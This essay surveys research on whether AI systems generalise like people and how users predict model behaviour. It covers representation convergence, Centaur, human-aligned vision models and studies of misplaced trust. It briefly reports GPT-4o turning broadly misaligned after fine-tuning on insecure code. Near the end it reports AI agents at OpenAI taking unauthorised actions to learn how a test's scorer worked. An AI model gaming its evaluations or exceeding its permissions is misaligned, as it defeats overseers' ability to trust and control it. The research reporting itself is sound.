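Betley, Warncke and colleagues had expected GPT-4o to learn only to write insecure code, and they call its broader misconduct unexpected. According to a blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), AI safety experts also failed to predict it in a survey registered in advance. This report is second-hand, and how badly the experts failed depends heavily on the wording of the survey question. For example, an expert who gave broad misconduct a one-in-five chance would have been surprised by it without being badly wrong.

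The insecure-code result made later ones easier to predict. Anyone who knew of it could have guessed that a model trained on risky financial advice would misbehave elsewhere too. How often it would misbehave was harder to guess, since rates of misbehavior range from almost zero to about half, depending on the model, the training examples and the form of the question. Betley, Cocola and colleagues offer no general theory of which examples will have broad effects, and think one may be hard to find.

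In the owl experiment, reading the training data would not have helped at all in predicting how the student would change, but knowing where the data came from would have, because the theorem gives the direction in which a student will move if it started as a copy of its teacher. Cloud and colleagues therefore recommend that safety tests examine the origins of models and their training data as well as the models' behavior.

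## Reasons to expect machines and people to converge

Fine-tuning experiments like these surprised people, and they may make learned systems look stranger than they usually are. There are good reasons to think that training mostly makes machines more like people. People and machines learn about the same world, language models learn from human writing, and developers train many systems on human judgements. If training does have this effect, premise 2, the claim that learned systems fill gaps in the evidence differently from people, should become less true as the systems improve.

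### One world to learn about

The argument from a shared world has three premises: the world has a structure that is useful for many tasks; any learner with enough experience and capacity will find that structure, whatever the learner is made of; and people and large models have enough of both. If all three are true, people and models should sort things in much the same way, and a good enough model should put a green orange with the other oranges.

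*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defends the second premise for neural networks. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. The paper proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one representation, a statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which an ideal reality lies behind the shadows on the wall.

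They give three reasons. Every additional task rules out some representations that were good enough for the earlier tasks, so a network that has to do many things has fewer options. A larger network is more likely to be able to reach the best option. And networks favour simple solutions, more strongly as they grow, which should keep a large one from settling on something needlessly elaborate. (This last reason assumes that much the same solutions are simple for every network, which the toy tasks of Teney and colleagues give some reason to doubt.)

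Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events. One common training method gives a network pairs of observations and rewards it for telling pairs that occurred close together from random pairs. The best similarity for the network to assign to observations $a$ and $b$ is then, apart from a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 2 percent of moments, and both occur in 1 percent. If they were unrelated, both would occur in only 0.04 percent, so the ratio is 25 and the similarity is about 3.2. Now suppose one network gets a photograph of each event and another gets a word for it. If every event has exactly one photograph and one word, both networks meet the same coincidences and arrive at the same similarities.

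Real photographs and sentences don't match up one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that touch conveys shape but not colour, and that a picture can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech. The proof also covers only networks, but they give an example of convergence with people. Language models trained only on text arrange colours much as people see them.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks can encode the same picture with completely different numbers, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together rather than the numbers themselves. In this invented example, an image network encodes photographs of five objects and a language model encodes their captions. The table lists each object's two nearest neighbours.

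| Object | Neighbours by photograph | Neighbours by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, avocado | 1 |
| Lemon | orange, tennis ball | orange, avocado | 1 |
| Avocado | lemon, orange | orange, lemon | 2 |
| Tennis ball | lemon, orange | racket, orange | 1 |
| Racket | avocado, tennis ball | tennis ball, lemon | 1 |

Six of the ten neighbours match, so the score is 0.6. This is only slightly better than chance, because with only four other objects to choose from, random choices would match half the time. In general, the chance score for $k$ neighbours among $n$ objects is $k/(n-1)$.

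Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, so the chance score was about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better tended to share more neighbours with image networks. But the scores reached only 0.16, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

### Agreement about kinds, less about details

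*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score for agreement between two models depends heavily on how many pictures there are to choose from. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. In a large one, an image network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. One such pair scored 0.135 with the original 1,024 pictures and 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of text models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

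Chance agreement also shrinks as a collection grows, so 0.135 is about 14 times chance, while 0.008 is about 12,000 times chance. The paper gives the second figure as 800 times, which would fit a collection of one million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so agreement on 1 percent of neighbours is still only partial.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the drop to the measure itself. The ten nearest pictures among 15 million are much closer to the original than the ten nearest among 1,024, so the larger test depends on finer distinctions. Both papers found that the score stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection.

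Still, language models and image networks seem to differ in their finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues compared them on photographs from ImageNet with long captions. On a measure that mostly reflects broad groupings, agreement between a language model and an image network was 83 to 92 percent of the agreement between two image networks. On a measure that ranks all pairs of pictures by similarity, it was only 51 to 58 percent. Agreement stopped improving once captions exceeded about 250 words, so missing information can't explain the whole gap. Among recent language models, those that do better on reasoning tests also no longer agree more with image networks.

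How a system treats a novel case often depends on details of this kind. Two systems can both separate fruit from furniture, yet one may group a green orange with the oranges and the other with the avocados.

Large models can also look alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that on some measures, networks with more numbers per layer score higher by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance score by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. After they corrected for it, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45.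 When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

Shi and colleagues object that this correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model, so they consider the question open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence weakens as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances, which fits better with Gröger and colleagues' conclusion.

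*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models were more similar to one another before training, when their parameters were random, than after it. On a scale where 1 means identical, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612. Chance effects like those Gröger and colleagues describe may have raised the first figure. But some of the resemblance between models probably comes from their shared design, which is no reason to expect them to resemble people.

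Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from changing a model's activity and watching its output. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each of many words, the change in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to find a single rotation that lines up one model's changes with another's. They then took the change that leads from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only from text. They had left this pair out when fitting the rotation. They rotated the change and added it to the activity of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that also accepts pictures, as it processed a photograph of a dog. Qwen then identified the animal as an elephant. The method also worked between language models and image classifiers whose training included no text.

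This is hard to explain unless the models organised these concepts in similar ways. But all these tests compare machines with machines, which might share traits that people lack. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which activity in networks resembles activity in brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that, if brains share the representation that models are approaching, larger and more capable models should match brain activity more closely. In CogGym, larger models did match people's answers better, but this could be simply because people wrote the text that the models learned from.

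### What human writing carries

The fruit sorter had only a label for oranges, but a language model is trained on many sentences about peeling, squeezing and ripening them. It could learn from these that a green orange is still an orange, without processing a picture of one. More generally, the argument from human writing is that people's concepts shape what they write, that a model has to track those concepts to predict the writing well, and that it will then apply them to new cases.

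Marcel Binz and co-workers tried to get a language model to predict people's choices directly. Their model, Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025, is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological models did. It still predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and on kinds of task that its training had not covered.

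Critics suspect that some of this success comes from shortcuts. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) mention the objection that Centaur finds patterns in people's sequences of answers instead of engaging with the tasks. Centaur's prompt includes a person's earlier choices, so if somebody has pressed the left button eight times in a row, "left" is a good guess for the ninth press, even without any information about what the buttons do. Lake and colleagues add that Centaur's successes are hard to interpret because its developers did not control Llama's training data. In CogGym, Centaur matched people slightly less well than the ordinary instruction-following Llama did.

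A model could predict people perfectly without reasoning as they do. A teacher who knows that a pupil forgets to carry can predict that he will add 36 and 59 and get 85, though she would get 95 herself. Similarly, Centaur predicts people's choices well, but this does not show what a chatbot built on Llama would choose when a user asks for its own answer, which is what someone relying on the chatbot needs to know.

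### Networks that acquire human biases

Lake and colleagues wanted networks that do the task themselves and make the mistakes people make. They started with a Bayesian model of how an ideal learner with certain preferences would do the task, and used it to generate at least 100,000 practice problems with answers. They trained a network with about 30 million parameters on these problems to imitate the Bayesian model. They then fine-tuned the network on people's actual answers and kept the version that best predicted answers they had set aside.

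In one task, 23 people learned 14 instructions in a made-up language. "Dax" means red and "zup" means yellow, while "dax blicket zup" means red, yellow, red. When they got new instructions, some of them longer, 80.7 percent of their answers followed the rules. In 24.4 percent of their mistakes, they gave one colour for each word. This pattern made up 10.4 percent of a neural network's mistakes before fine-tuning and 44.4 percent after. People also tended to keep colours in the order of the words even when a rule reversed that order. This accounted for 23.3 percent of their errors with that rule, compared with none of the network's before fine-tuning and 7 percent after. The fine-tuned network showed both human tendencies, though the first was stronger than in people and the second weaker.

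The researchers also used the method on three older experiments, including the number game, where fine-tuning moved the network towards simple rules such as "even numbers". In all three, the fine-tuned networks predicted people's answers better than the Bayesian models did. A network fine-tuned on data from one laboratory predicted answers in a second laboratory's version of the experiment almost as well as a network fine-tuned on the second laboratory's own data. The prompts mostly leave out people's earlier answers, so these networks can't easily use the shortcut that critics suspect Centaur uses.

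This is good evidence that a neural network can have human biases, but much weaker evidence that networks acquire them without help. Networks trained only on the human answers did far worse, so the researchers first had to supply a fairly good theory of human learning. A large language model has vastly more human data, but nobody has selected that data to teach these biases.

### Do models share the biases behind human language?

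Language is a natural place to look for shared biases, because models have learned it so well. A learner given questions such as "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that English moves the first "is" to the front, or that it moves the "is" of the main clause. Only the second rule correctly turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" English speakers follow the second rule, and linguists have long cited this as evidence that children start with a bias towards sentence structure over word order.

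Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, report that networks of an older type learned a rule based on word order in a 2018 study. In 2025, language models that other researchers trained on the same data, but with a more realistic training objective, learned one based on sentence structure instead. The seemingly lasting difference from people was therefore at least partly due to the training objective.

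Futrell and Mahowald's paper replies to commentators on an earlier article. One dispute is about "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language follows, such as one in which "not" is always the fourth word. Some critics hold that if models learn such languages as easily as real ones, they are too unlike people to reveal anything about human language. In 2024, Julie Kallini and co-workers tested models on English and several impossible variants of it. The commentators Bowers and Mitchell say that only two of the variants were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that all of them were. Both worked on the study, so they know it well but also have a stake in the dispute.

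They also argue that people might fail the critics' test. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and as well as the real one. So learning an impossible language does not set models apart from people, though the experiment does not show how similar their biases are.

Futrell and Mahowald think models share some, but not all, of the biases that make language learnable. One shared bias is information locality, a preference for languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. Biases of this kind make some languages easier to learn without ruling others out, and they may be useful for much besides language. For the same reason, they don't help much in predicting how a model will answer a question about blame or about an object under a cloth.

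Philip Resnik, another commentator, imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their internal mechanisms to correspond to human ones. Futrell and Mahowald expect more overlap than he does, because hard problems may have few good solutions, but they agree that researchers have to check for it.

### Training on human judgements

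Developers also teach models human judgements directly, for instance by rewarding a chatbot for answers that people prefer. The argument from training is that people can supply many such judgements, that a model can learn to match them, and that it will then judge as people do in cases the training left out, though this last step is doubtful.

A study published in *Nature* in November 2025 compared people with vision models. Lampinen and Greff (2025), who co-wrote the study, describe it in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, an article for Google DeepMind. The researchers showed people and models three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people chose the starfish. Most vision models chose the cat, because they gave more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

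To pick the odd one out of three images, a model measures how similar its representations of each pair are. If the fox and the starfish are the most similar pair, it picks the cat. The researchers found systematic mismatches with people in many kinds of vision model, including some trained without labels. This counts against the argument from a shared world, because models with very different training differed from people in similar ways.

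To change the models, the researchers had millions of human answers to such questions, from a collection called THINGS. But these covered only a few thousand pictures, and powerful models that trained on them directly soon fitted those pictures too closely and forgot other skills. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

1. They froze a large vision model, SigLIP-SO400M, and trained only a small added part on the human answers. This became the "teacher".
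2. The teacher answered millions of new odd-one-out questions about a million other pictures.
3. The researchers fine-tuned other models, the "students", on the teacher's answers.

Afterwards, representations of two dogs were closer together in the students, and those of an owl and a truck were further apart. The students agreed with people substantially more often on several tests, including a new set of odd-one-out questions, and they tended to be less certain where people took longer to decide. They also became much better at learning a category from one picture and at classifying pictures unlike those in their training. (Lampinen and Greff describe these gains in words and bar charts, without exact figures in the text.)

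The improvement on unfamiliar pictures matters most here because, according to premise 4, the trouble arises in novel cases. It suggests that human ways of grouping things are also useful to machines. But the vision transformers in Xu and colleagues' experiment showed that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee more humanlike mistakes. The student models also learned from a teacher model's predictions of what people would say. If those predictions are wrong for some unusual kind of picture, the students will learn the error.

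### Rare cases

Close agreement on average can hide complete disagreement about rare cases. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 oranges in a packing shed are green. A sorting machine that agrees with the manager about all the ripe oranges but none of the green ones still agrees with her 99.5 percent of the time.

Training the sorter on her judgements may not help. If she labels 200 randomly chosen oranges, there is a $0.995^{200}$, or about 37 percent, chance that none of them is green, in which case nothing in her labels would correct the sorter. She would do better to look for unusual fruit on purpose, but then she has to know what kind to look for. Human writing has a similar weakness, because people write less about rare situations, and many new situations have never come up before.

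### Systems that do better than people

If good learners converge on the structure of the world, they will agree with people only to the extent that people understand that structure correctly. A system that learns more than people know should therefore abandon some human concepts.

In Go, the shared rules of the game have already led a machine to much of what people know. In 2017, David Silver and co-workers at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people play, but later came to prefer some that were new to human players. It also learned some things in a different order from people, and was late to master ladders, a pattern of chase and capture that human beginners learn early.

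Go is a narrow task, and Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that have to do many things well. They think a specialised system might do better with a shortcut that has little to do with reality. They also suggest that models may resemble people partly because developers have been aiming for human-like systems. Developers who reward a model for correct proofs or working programs have a different aim, and their training does less to keep the model's methods close to human ones.

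Training on human ratings could bring a model's answers closer to what people judge to be good, since people can often recognise a good answer they could not have found themselves. When they can't, they may prefer a familiar mistake to an unfamiliar correct answer, and training on their ratings will then teach the model the same mistake.

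## How people predict what a model will do

If a model judges differently from people, its answers will surprise only those who expected it to answer as a person would. According to premise 3, most people do expect this, because they predict what a system will do by assuming that it generalises as a person would.

### Why this works with people

Someone who can solve hard algebra problems can almost always add. Teachers and employers constantly make this kind of inference, and it is rarely wrong. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call the assumption behind it an ability model, in which a person's chance of success rises with ability and falls with the task's difficulty, and largely the same tasks are difficult for everyone.

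If this is right, one answer can reveal a lot. Suppose a strong pupil gets 99 percent of easy problems right and 60 percent of hard ones, while a weak pupil gets 80 and 10 percent. The weak pupil is 20 times as likely to miss an easy problem, but only 2.25 times as likely to miss a hard one. A teacher who doesn't yet know the pupil should therefore treat a mistake on an easy problem as much stronger evidence that the pupil is weak. The same reasoning fails for a machine if the problems that people find easy aren't the ones it usually gets right.

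The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a more general method, the intentional stance, in which people treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player who knows nothing about how a computer is programmed can still predict that it will rescue its threatened queen. Dennett thought people were entitled to use the stance on anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts, regardless of how that thing works internally.

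The intentional stance assumes less than premise 3 does. It requires a system to pursue its goals sensibly, but not to find the same things hard as people do. It is therefore little help in predicting mistakes, since a rational agent that can solve differential equations should also be able to count the letters in a word. When a system malfunctions, Dennett advised looking at its design. That is harder with a learned system, because nobody wrote its rules.

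### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these inferences directly. They call the way people infer, from answers they have seen a system give, where else it will succeed or fail the human generalisation function. Let $f$ be a model and $x$ a question, and let $b(x\mid f)$ be a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer $x$ correctly. The person then sees the model's answer to another question, $x'$. The human generalisation function gives the new belief, $b(x\mid x',f)$, and the change is

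$$\Delta(x\mid x',f) = b(x\mid x',f) - b(x\mid f).$$

If a person thinks a model has a 60 percent chance of correctly answering a question about metabolism, and lowers this to 40 percent after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, the change in probability is −0.2.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements online, using questions from 79 tasks in law, medicine, logic and other subjects. With most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. For example, people learn nothing about a model's ability to do arithmetic from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs likely to change people's beliefs, and used more of those as the survey went on.

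People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a simple formula based only on whether the model's first answer was correct and 50 percent for guessing. The test probably overstates BERT's accuracy, because the researchers took the test pairs from the two extremes of BERT's earlier predictions, and these should be easier to tell apart than ordinary pairs. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 percent) than after a right one (32 percent).

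In a smaller test, participants saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles without knowing whether a person or a model had given them. When participants were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, their predictions were correct more often for people than for models. The human answers came from only 15 people, but the result is what we would expect from premise 3.

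Dreyfuss and Raux found that people partly adjust their predictions when a machine is doing the task. They asked participants to predict how a random person or ChatGPT would do on school mathematics problems. Predicted performance fell as the problems got harder for people, but only about half as steeply for ChatGPT (a slope of −0.32, against −0.65). Even the smaller drop was too steep, because the success of GPT-3.5, the version they used, was almost unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It got 82 percent of the 414 problems right, compared with 67 percent for people.

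Projection can also make people trust a system too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust, and 39 percent of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the others. But most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so one strange mistake was poor evidence of their overall quality.

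### How a better model can do more harm

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable model can be worse to use if people misjudge where it works. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model can do more, but people may wrongly trust it with single-variable problems.

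Suppose an engineering office has 100 calculations to do: 50 in arithmetic, 30 in multivariable calculus and 20 in single-variable calculus. Each correct answer saves £10, and each wrong one costs £100 to fix. An engineer tries the first model, sees it fail at calculus, and uses it only for arithmetic. She then tries the second model on a few multivariable problems, sees it succeed, and uses it for all 100 calculations.

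| Model | Accuracy on all 100 | Calculations given to it | Right | Wrong | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | +£500 |
| Second | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 | −£1,200 |

She would have earned £800 with the second model if she had not used it for single-variable calculus. She was not careless, because almost everyone who can do the harder kind of calculus can also do the easier kind. She does worse with the second model than with the first whenever a wrong answer costs more than £15.

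Her decision also depends on how confident she needs to be. If a wrong answer costs $\alpha$ times what a right one saves, using the model is worthwhile on average when her belief $b$ satisfies

$$b \ge \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is 10, so she needs to be about 91 percent sure. The formula protects her only if her beliefs are accurate.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's estimated beliefs matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, had the best, 0.392. They conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

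This result is weaker than the engineering example suggests. At the 99-to-1 setting, the score is almost exactly one minus people's average confidence in the answers that the model got wrong. That confidence was about 62 percent for GPT-4 and 61 percent for Alpaca. BERT estimated these confidence levels, and each score rests on 500 pairs of questions, so a one-point gap may be chance. The score also doesn't reflect how many wrong answers a model gives. A model that made half as many mistakes would do less harm in total, even if people trusted each mistake slightly more. The study therefore gives good reason to think that people are no better at telling when GPT-4 is wrong than when weak models are, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm.

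### Do models fail on what people find hard?

People could reasonably use their own sense of difficulty to predict a model's failures if models mostly failed on what people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*), with models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They set the models five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and ranked the items by measures that match people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum.

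Nearly all the models got fewer items right as the items became harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to how well a model would do. This differs from what Dreyfuss and Raux found with school mathematics, perhaps because the range of difficulty was much wider here. Sums, for example, had between one and a hundred digits.

But the models also made mistakes on very easy items, and users needed to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items. Newer models also gave wrong answers where older ones had avoided answering or produced something unusable. When people checked the answers, they often accepted wrong ones, even on items they recognised as hard. Only easy sums and many of the anagrams were fairly safe, because anyone can check them quickly.

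That study left out reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) provides better evidence, using 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's national college entrance exam. The share of examinees who missed each problem is public and based on very large numbers of test-takers.

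With reasoning switched on, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4 percent of the problems right, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 93.2 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 87.6 percent. Park and colleagues fitted a straight line relating each model's error rate to the examinees' error rate. For leading models, the line rose by less than 0.4 points for each point of human error, and GPT-5.1's line started at −9.4. GPT-5.1's line therefore gives an error rate of at most about 11 percent on problems that half the examinees missed, and 27 percent on problems that nine in ten missed. These models, all from late 2025, still fail more often on problems that more people miss, but they fail so rarely that human difficulty is little help in predicting the result on any one problem. Across all the models tested with reasoning on, human difficulty explained 18 percent of the variation in average accuracy between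 problems.

Turning reasoning on sometimes led a model to miss problems it usually got right with reasoning off. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B did this on 11 of 204 problems that fewer than 60 percent of examinees missed. A teacher would expect a pupil who spends more time on an easy problem to do at least as well.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a mismatch that is harder to reconcile with the ability model. The researchers made well-known puzzles trivial by changing them. A river-crossing puzzle, for example, becomes trivial if the boat can hold everyone. Leading reasoning models of the time did very well on the originals but tended to fail the trivial versions, often because they reproduced parts of the familiar solution. These models are now more than a year old, so such failures may have become rarer, but the results still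 show that solving the hard version of a puzzle was poor evidence that a model could solve the easy one.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that a long pause while a model reasons would mislead users who took it as a warning of failure. As models reasoned more, the length of their working increasingly followed how hard people found a problem, and was less closely related to the model's own chance of failing.

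### Expecting a model to choose as we would

Many decisions have no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested whether people can predict what a model will choose in such cases. They had 300 Americans make choices in nine economic problems, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or risk on a bet. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a user in the same problems and one new one, and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction. Participants were not told that the chatbot was GPT-4o.

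In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also leaned towards their own choices, so that those who gave more to the stranger expected the chatbot to give more. He and colleagues model a person's prediction as

$$\rho\,a + (1-\rho)\,\bar a + r\,d,$$

where $a$ is the person's own choice, $\bar a$ is the average human choice, and $d$ is the difference between the model's choice and that average. Someone with accurate expectations has $\rho = 0$ and $r = 1$. Now take a person who gives away 20 tokens when the average is 40 and the model gives 60. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.25, the prediction is 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 tokens, which is well short of 60.

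Later, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices in the same way. Their predictions leaned towards their own choices about as much, but were substantially more accurate. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because it suggests that people use the same method to predict models and other people, and that it works better on other people. The size of the error may have changed since, as GPT-4o is an old model and had to answer without reasoning.

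Expectations like these can leave a user worse off when a model improves. Suppose that her own guess is typically off by 10 and that her loss is the square of the error, so guessing gives a loss of 100. The model is always off by 21, but she expects it to be off by half that, 10.5, for a loss of about 110, so she makes her own guess. The developer then improves the model so that it is off by only 19. She now expects an error of 9.5 and a loss of about 90, so she relies on the model, and her actual loss rises from 100 to 361.

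### Asking the model to explain itself

A user could ask the model why it gave an answer, rather than imagine a person in its place. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals do. The user will then expect it to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled her about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

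Researchers call this test counterfactual simulatability. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a good explanation should let people predict how the model will handle other questions, and those predictions should be right. An explanation can meet both standards even if it gives a false account of the model's steps, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did addition did.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), each tested model's explanations made its behaviour easier to predict. The share of correct predictions rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, which is equivalent to going from 70 to 80 percent correct. Beyond a modest level of ability, stronger models did not reliably give more useful explanations. Other language models made the predictions, so the study shows that the explanations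 contain useful information, but not that people would use it.

Explanations are less useful for open-ended tasks. If a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can guess that its summary of an Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony, but can guess little else about the summary. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Asking for an explanation can also make its answers less accurate, so the user may get an explanation of an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

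### Learning a model's habits

A dog owner who has seen her dog hide from fireworks can predict that it will hide again without supposing that it thinks like a person. If users also learn from experience how a model behaves, premise 3 applies only to beginners, and the resulting mistakes should disappear with practice.

People can predict some machines that are nothing like them, such as pocket calculators. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites studies in which people could often predict when and how a system would misclassify a picture, though some mistakes puzzled them.

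Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

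People may readily learn a strange pattern when they can see it laid out, but they seem to have learned rather little from how many mistakes the tool made. For someone indifferent to risk, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54 percent chance of success, when the tool had succeeded 90 percent of the time. A bid of 21 cents implies 42 percent, when it had succeeded 50 percent of the time. People may have bid low partly because they doubted their own skill, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

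Dreyfuss and Raux gave people much more practice, with 60 rounds of assigning mathematics problems either to a person or to an AI system and seeing whether their choice succeeded. The AI answered 66 percent of problems correctly, whether they were marked blue or green. People answered 78 percent of the blue problems correctly but only 23 percent of the green ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55 percent of participants ended up with this policy, and 34 percent chose the AI for everything.

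Bad luck probably explains some of the mistakes. Somebody who tried each option on 15 blue problems would have about a 30 percent chance of seeing the AI do at least as well as the person. But when another group played the same game with the AI described as a "black box", 73 percent found the best policy and only 15 percent chose the AI for everything. Both groups had the same odds of bad luck, so the human-like presentation must have made learning harder.

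Even the more successful group had help that users seldom get. They could see from the colours which problems belonged together, and they learned the result of each choice immediately. A user who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never find out that it was wrong, and nobody marks the questions on which the chatbot is unreliable. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports another experiment, in which people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence against this.

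Everyday experience with a chatbot doesn't seem to help people much in predicting how it will handle new tasks. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI chatbots were better at predicting GPT-4o's choices. Users may still learn something, but the result suggests that what they learn applies mainly to tasks like those they have used the chatbot for. Someone who uses it to write emails, for example, has little chance to see how it gambles. Dog owners' knowledge of their dogs has similar limits, but they seldom have to predict how a dog will do at something no dog has tried.

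A dog also stays the same dog, whereas developers replace models every few months. Park and colleagues compared how much reasoning helped two successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which reached comparable accuracy on the Korean exam. They counted the problems on which a model's error rate was higher than the examinees', and measured how far reasoning reduced the share of such problems among hard and easy items. With Sonnet 4, the share fell by 4.0 percentage points more on the easy items. With Sonnet 4.5, it fell by 24.3 points more on the hard ones. (A diagram in the paper says that a model with a high score on this measure fails where people fail, but the formula doesn't imply that.)

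A user who had learned when to switch on reasoning for the older version would therefore have had to relearn this for the newer one. Nobody seems to have tested directly how well users' expectations hold after such a change. Researchers could have people work with one version for a month, ask them to predict the next version's answers, and compare their predictions with those of people who had used neither. If the experienced users did worse on the items where the two versions differ, knowing how the old version behaved would have made their predictions less accurate.

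## Predicting a model without assuming it thinks like a person

Imagining a person in a model's place is only one way to predict it, so a model that differs from people may still be predictable. People predict many things in other ways. Sailors, for example, had tables of high tides long before anyone could explain the timing of the tides.

A system that resembles people can still be hard to predict. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI took unauthorised actions that the company had not anticipated, even though their apparent motive was one any student would understand. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

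### Two programs that are right 90 percent of the time

Suppose two programs read the same 1,000 invoices and each misreads 100. Program A fails almost only on handwriting, while Program B's mistakes follow no visible pattern.

| | Program A | Program B |
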